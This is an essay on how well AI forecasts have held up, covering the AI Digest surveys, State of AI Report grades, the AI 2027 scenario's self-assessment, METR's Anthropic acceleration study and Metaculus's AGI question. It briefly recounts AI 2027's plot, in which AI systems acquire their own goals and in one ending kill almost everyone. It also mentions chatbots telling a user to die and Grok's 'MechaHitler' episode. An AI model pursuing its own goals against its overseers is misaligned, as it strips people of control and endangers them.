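The survey had 421 respondents after filtering. The organisers advertised it on Twitter, in a newsletter and among people they knew, so the sample leans towards people who already shared their interests. According to Epoch AI, which wrote up the results with the organisers, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

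A few were well-known forecasters. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford came 14th.

### Forecasts and results

Five of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. The table compares the median forecast with the result for these five and for two questions about the wider world. The figures in brackets in the second column are the scores OpenAI claimed for o3, a model it announced while the survey was open.

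| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
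| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was more accurate than an assumption of no change on every row except the last, even with o3's scores as the starting point. On that row, public concern, assuming no change would have missed by less than 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecast missed by almost 1.4. But "no change" is easy to beat in a field that was moving this fast, and Epoch AI, unlike the XPT's organisers, does not compare the forecasts with an extrapolated trend.

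The pooled FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect, partly by luck. The median answer given before o3 was announced was about 30 points too low, the median given afterwards was about 10 points too high, and the two errors happened to cancel when the organisers pooled the answers. People who answered later also had an advantage on the leaderboard. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall but eighth among the 138 who forecast before o3, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Cotra's third place is more impressive because she answered about a week before the announcement.

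### Why the benchmarks were easier to forecast

The largest miss was on revenue, which was almost twice the median forecast. Some forecasters may have misread the question and predicted revenue for the whole year, which for a growing company is much lower than annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve). But of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full year.

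An outdated starting figure probably did more harm. The organisers' $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year the true figure for OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low. The companies' revenue had been roughly $1.7 billion in late 2023, so an analyst who knew the right figure and assumed the same growth rate for another year would have forecast about $24 billion. This calculation is made in hindsight, but it suggests that respondents were too cautious about growth as well as badly informed about current revenue.

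Cotra also underestimated revenue, forecasting $17 billion. In a review of her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She notes that this reverses the conventional wisdom that people underestimate test scores and overestimate usefulness.

Epoch AI attributes the gap mainly to forecasters having better data on benchmarks, since anyone can look up past scores and extrapolate from them. AI companies also work directly on raising these scores, and some have staff whose job is to improve their results on SWE-bench Verified. Nobody can work on public opinion in this way, and Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a round number for it.

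The table exaggerates the contrast between forecasts of benchmarks and forecasts of real-world outcomes, because a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, which limits the size of a miss, while revenue has no ceiling. On Cybench, the median forecast implied that AI would still fail 38% of the tasks, and it failed 18%. Measured by failures, the forecast was wrong by a factor of about two, much like the revenue forecast. The respondents did not extend the existing trend, and some thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking tasks for fear of scrutiny. The organisers also gave them an outdated record of 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%.

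Respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and between a third and two fifths of those who answered each question did so. On the benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result, close to the 80% target. On revenue and public concern, only 65% did. This difference fits Epoch AI's explanation, but the results are not strong evidence about calibration. One unexpected result can make many people's ranges miss at once, so hundreds of ranges on seven questions are closer to seven tests than to hundreds.

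### Short and long timelines

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their accuracy scores averaged −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the others, on a scale that ran from about −6 to 2, where higher was better. If the groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten (p = 0.39).

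One reason is that progress was faster than expected on some benchmarks, such as Cybench, and slower on others, such as SWE-bench Verified. Another is that forecasts of when HLMI will arrive depend on more than benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think HLMI is decades away, because good scores may be weak evidence that AI can do whole jobs.

The survey also included few real sceptics. 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, and most of the "long timelines" group thought it would arrive in the 2030s. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence about people who expect it in 2070.

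Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, remarks that the results would "naively" indicate that HLMI is on track for 2030, because the group's median date for HLMI was 2030 and its benchmark forecasts were about right. But people with later dates did just as well, which counts against that inference.

### Questions that changed after people had answered them

Lifland chose the scoring method, decided how the questions resolved and also took part, staying anonymous on the leaderboard because of his other roles. Most answers came from published figures, so he had less room for favouritism than Ray Kurzweil did when he marked his own predictions. He still had to make many decisions, because several of the things being measured changed during the year.

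OSWorld changed most. Its developers, the research group XLANG, fixed more than 300 problems and renamed it OSWorld-Verified. A trader on *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a Manifold betting market tied to the survey, noted that the new version raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from at most 28% to about 36% but lowered an OpenAI agent's score from 36% to about 31%. Lifland told the traders that he would use the original version, estimating the score if necessary, or else void the question.

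Epoch AI first published a top OSWorld result of 66.3% and later replaced it with 72.6%, which matches the score the software company Simular (2025) announced for its own agent on 16 December. The revision doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. It also moved the best AI from below the human score of about 72.4% to just above it, so the answer to a yes-or-no question on whether AI would match people on OSWorld would have changed after publication.

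Other questions depended on OpenAI's ratings of its own models. In 2023 the company adopted a scale from low to critical for four kinds of risk, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this system. It stopped rating persuasion, which left that question without an answer, and changed how it tracked chemical and biological risks. The organisers announced in May that the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks would also resolve as ambiguous, but Epoch AI's final table lists it as a yes, apparently because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard.

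That decision affects the score. The median probability of an increase was 60% for the cybersecurity rating and 65% for model autonomy, and both ratings rose. Counting only these two gives an average Brier score of 0.14. Counting CBRN, which had a median of 30%, as a yes raises the average to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every question.

Some benchmarks turned out to be faulty as well. SWE-bench Verified checks a repair by running tests on the altered software, so a badly written test can reject a correct repair. In its review of the survey, Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty and doubted that this explained why scores had stopped near 81%. OpenAI then audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. In February 2026 it announced that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct answers,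 as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would have scored about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%. A higher score was still possible, since different models had between them solved 87% of the problems, including some of the faulty ones. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push scores up. The respondents' overshoot of seven points, and a similar one in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, may therefore be due to the test as well as the forecasters, though nobody can say how much.

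Other rows had smaller problems. The RE-Bench question covered seven tasks, but the result of 1.13 covers only five. On public concern, Epoch AI's 0.625% depends on which months are averaged, while Cotra gives 1%, using the same Gallup poll for December 2025 alone. People overestimated public concern by either figure, but the outcome of a bet with a threshold of 0.8% would depend on which one was used.

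### The 2026 survey

The organisers repeated the exercise for 2026 and closed the survey on 25 January. The questions run until 31 December, so the results are due after that.

This time some of the rules cover what happens if a benchmark changes or disappears. One question uses an internal OpenAI test and, under the rules quoted in Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*, resolves as ambiguous if the company publishes no results that year. Another uses Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest problems, and switches to an updated version if Epoch AI releases one of comparable difficulty.

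That rule already matters for FrontierMath Tier 4. In February, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* introduced a corrected set after errors were found in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the corrected Tier 4. If the organisers accept the new set as comparable, the traders' Brier score for that outcome will be 0.92. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of a similar question, *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*. The errors also cast some doubt on the 40.7% that made the 2025 forecast look so exact.

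Cotra published separate forecasts for 2026, and one of them looked too low within weeks. It was for the longest task an AI system could complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January her median was 24 hours, with one-in-five chances of less than 15 and of more than 40. The evaluator METR then estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could already complete tasks of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She also doubted that METR, where she now works, could build tasks long enough to measure this, so it may be impossible to tell how far the best systems beat her January forecast.

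Her forecasts in words were harder to judge. She had given about an 80% chance that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science journal. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she recalls first deciding that this forecast had clearly failed, then finding the question more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### The State of AI Report's 69 predictions

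The investor Nathan Benaich and his firm, Air Street Capital, have published the State of AI Report every year since 2018. Each edition ends with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them as hits, partials or misses. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 predictions graded so far. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit. The predictions made in 2025 did worse than usual, with two hits, five partials and three misses.

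The State of AI Report keeps a complete public record of its predictions, including the failures, which neither Kahn nor RAND did for their long-range forecasts. It grades its own predictions, but prints a reason beside each verdict so that readers can disagree. The grading is often strict about timing. The 2018 report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. The 2019 report counted this as a miss, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

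Other grades are generous, as the scorecard in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) makes it possible to check.

| Prediction | Grade | Published reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021: a small image-recognition model matches the record of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters | Hit | A model scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters |
| 2023: an AI-generated song enters the Billboard top ten or Spotify's Top Hits 2024 | Hit | An earlier song "already did this"; another reached number 27 in Germany |
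| 2023: a large AI company acquires or builds a specialist chip company | Hit | OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly raising money; cloud companies were designing chips |
| 2025: opposition to data centres sways some American elections in 2026 | Partial | The November elections had not yet taken place |

If the three hits in the table were counted as misses, the success rate would fall from 48% to 43%. The State of AI Report also says that it never edits the wording of a prediction, but its scorecard notes that the 2024 edition had "broadened" the chip prediction to include building a chip company as well as acquiring one.

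The State of AI Report gives no probabilities for its predictions, so nobody can tell whether 33 hits out of 69 is good. The report argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of its predictions are about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. If the events had an average chance of 25%, a forecaster with no special insight would expect about 17 hits, and 33 would be remarkable. If the average chance was 50%, the same forecaster would expect 34 or 35, slightly more than the report got.

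At least five of the State of AI Report's predictions were that things would stay much as they were. In 2024, for example, the report predicted that challengers would not dent Nvidia's position, and in 2019 that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles that year. The leader drove 1.45 million. Four of the five predictions were hits and the other was a partial. Unless forecasters state probabilities beforehand, readers cannot tell a bold success from a safe one or calculate a Brier score. With partials counted as misses, the score for the full set would be about 0.43 if every prediction had been given a 90% probability, and about 0.25 if every prediction had been given 48%.

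The authors believe they predict technology and the companies that build it better than they predict dealmakers and governments, but their evidence is thin. In their July 2026 analysis, which gave half credit for partly correct predictions, predictions about research scored 63% and those about geopolitics 38%, but only four were about geopolitics. Their six predictions about policy, which also concern governments, scored 67%.

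The 2026 edition makes nine new predictions. Some are specific, such as one that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. Another reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It includes no definition of AGI and no test for whether it has arrived. Next year, the people who wrote the prediction will decide whether it came true.

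## AI 2027: a scenario graded by its own authors

The AI Futures Project, which helped run the AI Digest survey, also grades its own predictions, which extend well beyond one year. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 with a scenario that runs to 2030, and ten months later the project reported how well real events were keeping pace with it.

### What the scenario claimed

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project and wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland summarises the plot in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Until the end of 2026, AI mostly gets better at coding, and by early 2026 AI software progress is 1.5 times as fast as people could manage alone. In early 2027 AI comes close to automating coding, and China steals the leading company's model. Over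 the rest of 2027 AI systems improve themselves until they far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task.

By then the systems show signs of having their own goals, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the race continues, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, changes its methods and keeps control, partly through luck.

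According to an Astral Codex Ten passage preserved on Scene Wiki's *AI 2027* page, about half of AI's growth since 2020 has come from better algorithms. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and computing power did not grow, overall progress would still be about five times as fast. The passage is a reply to the objection that AI research needs computing power, which better software cannot supply.

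The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. By publication his median had moved somewhat later, though the whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Lifland says the team mostly kept the dates because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The supplementary forecasts were later still. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the team's model gave December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", and Lifland's own median was 2030.

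Many of the details were never meant to be likely. Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AIs develop in the story. He also explains why a story made up only of the most likely events would be unrealistic. If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

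This is a fair defence of the plot, much like the one Kahn and Wiener offered for their book. But it does not cover the accompanying numbers on benchmarks, revenue and computing power, which the team itself calls "concrete, falsifiable predictions".

### The earlier scenario that lent it authority

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a story covering the next five years. In his launch post for *AI 2027*, he calls the story his most popular blog post and says he had intended to continue it to AGI but "chickened out". The biography that he and Lifland published at the launch describes him as a researcher "whose previous AI predictions have held up well".

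Readers who went back to the 2021 post tended to agree. One credited it with foreseeing heavy investment in language-model products that did not quite work, a relative lull in 2024, systems that reason in steps, and persistent trouble with AI agents. One of its mistakes was about propaganda. Kokotajlo had remarked that AI propaganda was less effective than feared, and he confirmed in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that he was referring to the 2021 post. Readers chose these examples themselves, and a full count of the post's claims could give a different impression.

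Kokotajlo also says that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2021 thought the post seemed about right. If so, he was ahead of the public but perhaps not of other insiders, whose opinions would be the natural baseline for judging his forecast. He considers *AI 2027* more speculative than the post because it follows ordinary trends for about two years and then describes an intelligence explosion. The 2021 post is therefore some evidence that he can extrapolate trends in AI, which supports the scenario's account of 2025 and 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about 2027, when those trends are supposed to break.

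### The pace of progress

In its February 2026 review, the AI Futures Project gave each prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means the quantity moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

The market value of the leading company is a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. Growth that took two or three months in the scenario took six or seven in reality, which gives a multiplier of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the exact days. Lifland later gave the team's figure as 44%.

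The team then combined 15 predictions into a headline figure of roughly 65%. It averaged the predictions within each category, such as benchmarks or revenue, and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The team considers computing power less informative than what AI can do, so it did not want that subject to dominate the result.

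That is a sensible reason, and the team picked the less flattering number. But it chose the weights after seeing the results, and that choice affects the new dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence runs from about 21 to about 33 months after April 2025. Dividing both numbers by the multiplier gives the new dates.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
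| 1 (as in the scenario) | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 0.84 (median of predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.75 (mean of predictions) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 (headline) | December 2027 | June 2029 |

At 0.65 of the scenario's pace, for example, 21 months become 32 and 33 months become 51. After allowing for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, the team estimated a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's own median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

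The division assumes that one multiplier applies to the whole story. The graded part describes companies improving AI in the usual way, while the takeoff depends on AI speeding up its own development. Someone could predict 2025 perfectly and still be wrong about whether that feedback will happen. Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slower, messier change mostly agree about events before very capable AI arrives. Lifland replied that careful observers should find some evidence before then, and Second Thoughts softened its wording, but neither claimed that the 2025 results had settled the matter.

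### Ahead of the story and behind it

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, and Kokotajlo and Lifland write in comments on Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario. Lifland adds that valuations were about on trend by spring 2026, close to the scenario's $1 trillion for that April, so the valuation multiplier had risen from 0.44 to about 1 within months. A private company's valuation tends to jump when it raises money, so a grade can depend heavily on the date of the last funding round.

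The largest miss among the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair that later proved faulty. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The AI Futures Project did not compare its predictions with a baseline. On this benchmark, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate, with an error of 2.5 points against the scenario's 10.5. On revenue, which was growing several-fold a year, the same forecast would have been far less accurate than the scenario.

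"Uplift", how much AI speeds up AI research, was the most important quantity that lagged, because the whole takeoff depends on it. Its multiplier was only 17%. Second Thoughts took this to mean that uplift was 17% of what Kokotajlo and Lifland had predicted, and both objected. Kokotajlo said uplift had risen about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point, because they had since cut their estimate for early 2025. Lifland said the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a multiplier of 83% by the team's own definition.

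The choice of starting point can change the grade, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the scenario predicted that uplift would rise from 1.2 to 1.5, and the team now thinks it rose from 1.0 to 1.25. Measured from the original starting point, uplift has gained 0.05 of the predicted 0.3, a pace of 17%. Measured from the revised one, it has gained 0.25, a pace of 83%. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so the graders have to estimate both the starting and current values.

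### The error in the time-horizon graph

METR estimates a system's 50% time horizon, the longest task it can complete half the time, from a curve of success against task length. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always much shorter. In January 2026 METR increased its number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

This measure was central to the scenario's dates. One of the two methods in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* extends METR's trend to estimate when AI will become a superhuman coder, able to do the coding work in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

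The team's published graph of this trend contained an error. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that the 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a correct run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The same measurements therefore put progress well behind the scenario or slightly ahead of it, depending on which line they were compared with. The team disclosed the mistake and gave both figures, but an outside grader using only the published graph would have judged that the forecast had clearly missed.

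### What the grade cannot settle

A pace multiplier rescales a scenario's timeline to match events, so unlike the Brier or log score, it cannot show that a forecaster did worse than a coin toss. If AI had progressed at a tenth of the predicted speed, the method would have returned 0.1 and a takeoff beginning in 2042. A single scenario also leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty. Lifland could expect a superhuman coder in 2030 and still put his name on a scenario that reached one in 2027, so grading the scenario does not measure how accurate his own forecast was.

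The AI 2027 team wrote, interpreted and graded its own predictions. Outsiders can check much of the grading of the numerical predictions because the team published its inputs and calculations. The team had more freedom in grading the qualitative claims, and it judged most of them to be on pace. One was that advertisements for AI agents would promise to order a burrito. The team graded this passage as seemingly correct because an OpenAI agent booked a trip in its launch animation. It also considered the account of coding agents that take instructions through Slack or Teams "fairly accurate", though it doubted that people used them much in those programs.

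The team judged some predictions more strictly. It conceded that the race between companies was closer than in the scenario, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine. It also dismissed its prediction about how companies would instruct their models as "an easy one" because it was already true at publication. The team had predicted no more incidents as extreme as a chatbot telling a user to die. It listed Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as a potential counterexample but could not decide whether it counted, because users had partly provoked it.

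Outsiders who graded the same scenario reached different answers. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September, about one month late. Five months of predicted progress had taken six months, a pace of about 0.83 times the scenario's, which is closer to the team's alternative figures than to its headline figure.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, using 75% as their working figure. They also stopped grading the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, because both sets were old. Part of the rise from 65% to 75% may therefore come from the change in what they graded rather than from faster progress, although dropping the computing power predictions, which were mostly on pace, may have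 lowered the estimate. Dropping old predictions makes sense when estimating the current pace, but a track record has to include them.

The team also acknowledged some clear failures in the same update. The scenario had China's government consolidating its AI companies in mid-2026, which had not happened as far as the team knew. Its biggest numerical miss was on how much the public cared about AI. The team thought AI had become more prominent even though its chosen survey showed no change, and wondered whether it should have picked a better measure. The survey may have been a poor measure, but forecasters are also tempted to blame the measure when a prediction fails.

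### Forecasts with probabilities

The team has also published probability forecasts for milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that its company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The team now updates these forecasts every few months.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. They now thought METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings).

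By August, Lifland and colleagues had come to prefer extrapolating coding uplift, because it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one, the part due to AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. That part must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the arrival of an Automated Coder in May 2028.

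The result depends heavily on an uncertain starting value. Kokotajlo thought 1.04 was roughly a lower bound for current uplift, based on a METR study of software developers. With that starting value, the AI part needs almost nine doublings, and the date becomes spring 2030. Staff at Anthropic had reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey.

The August update also made explicit that the forecasts assume companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. The team had not been clear about this before, and its members had not all assumed the same thing. A forecast cannot be scored fairly under a different assumption from the one used to make it.

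### METR's visit to Anthropic

Three months later the dates moved sharply again. METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the main result, that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on the company's internal capability index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

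In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI alone, roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, which they calculated was five months ahead of the scenario. The 1.7 covers all AI progress, while the scenario's uplift covers only software. If software accounts for half of progress, the scenario's uplift of 1.9 at the end of 2026 would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.45, compared with 1.7.

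All the contributors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. The term means an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median forecast for it had been about 2030. In August he had written that he was glad he had forecast a superhuman coder later than the team's model did.

The update also contains the team's clearest failure on a stated probability. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the model-based ones, put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7x by November at less than 4%. If METR is right that this happened, the forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92. Lifland and colleagues reported this near the top of their post and looked for the reasons, but reached no firm conclusion.

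It is harder to say whether METR is right. Lorica reports that the estimate of acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. With 1.4 and the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.3, and the August forecast would look much less bad. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check the choice. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details could help others go faster.

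Other observers changed their views less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found it odd that the result surprised people, since the companies had been saying much the same. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and writes that past predictive failures are not what matters. He may be right when it comes to deciding how to prepare, but those failures do matter for deciding how much to trust the new dates. A team that has just seen something happen that it gave a one-in-25 chance has reason to widen its range as well as move it. The methods in the November update did give a fairly wide range, from February 2027 to mid-2028.

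The new forecast will also be difficult to settle. It assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but the same post urges companies to slow down. If they do, people may disagree about whether the slowdown was substantial enough to void the forecast.

### Minutes or months

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued the same month in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR's charts and the scenario both exaggerate what AI can do. He used data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The scenario's original chart projected that AI would by now complete tasks that take months, which Naam considers more than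 100 times too long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than either projection.

Part of the gap comes from METR's definition of task length, which is the time a generally skilled programmer needs. An expert who knows the project may need a tenth of that. Naam acknowledges that the scenario's authors warned of such a gap, though not one this large. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that METR's tasks and randomly chosen company tasks differ by only a factor of two or three, and reports no rapid growth in that difference. The estimate appears to refer to the 50% horizon, which may explain some of the disagreement.

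An 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to a task's length. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task's length doubles, so that a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours. If 15% of real tasks fail whatever their length, because the request was confused, the system must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. That requires odds of 16 to one instead of four to one, which cuts the 80% horizon to one hour. The 50% horizon falls only to about 11 hours. Naam tried to correct for such failures at OpenAI and says his conclusions hardly change, but a small error in the correction would have a large effect.

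Naam's figures bear on the assumption that success on METR-style tasks will carry over to AI research, but they do not refute the scenario's benchmark forecast, which was about the tasks themselves. As he notes, even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at one every four months and much longer if the slow growth he sees at OpenAI continues. His data and METR's report are also partly compatible, since AI could speed up a laboratory by doing very many short tasks under supervision. But he points out that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and he cites economists who attribute much of it to greater spending.

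The scenario's next figures to be checked are for the end of 2026. They include annualised revenue of $55 billion for the leading company and, in a central run of the April 2025 model, an 80% coding horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. Naam reports that METR's 80% estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 was four hours. To reach 120 hours, the horizon would have to double about every two months for the rest of the year. The AI Futures Project warned in February that longer horizons would be harder to measure, and it doubted that even the full set of results would show whether the takeoff will begin in 2027.

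## Metaculus's question on "weakly general AI": precise criteria that are hard to settle

The AI 2027 team decided for itself what its predictions meant and how well they did. On Metaculus, question writers set the criteria before anyone forecasts, and the site's staff decide the answer. This works well for most questions, but it has not worked for the site's best-known question about AI, which has been open since January 2020 and depends partly on a contest that nobody holds any more.

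### How Metaculus works

Anyone can sign up and forecast. Members enter a probability on yes-or-no questions and spread their probability across possible dates on date questions. They can revise their forecasts as often as they like. The site publishes the community's median forecast, giving more weight to recent forecasts, and also shows the quartiles for date questions. Once the answer is known, staff resolve the question, and members receive log-based scores that count towards a public record.

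On Metaculus, 99 members forecast how full Italy's natural gas storage would be on 15 May 2026. According to the site, their median forecast was 54.7% and the actual level was 54.26%. On a question like that, Metaculus comes close to passing all five tests of accountability. But many members use pseudonyms, so a bad score may damage only the reputation of a username.

### The four criteria

The AI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), has attracted about 1,800 forecasters. An older version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called the system "artificial general intelligence" without the word "weakly". It explained that AGI is hard to define and that the question therefore relied on established tests. A single system must be able to do four things:

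- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande, or on a comparable test on which people score at least 90% (these tests ask what a word like "it" refers to in a sentence);
- match the 75th percentile of human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
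- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so that it could, for instance, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress through the game. This rules out four specialised programs joined together.

The mathematics score is the easiest to check. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700, well above 600. But AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't confirm that a model was trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande, just short of the threshold, and few people doubt that today's much stronger models would pass.

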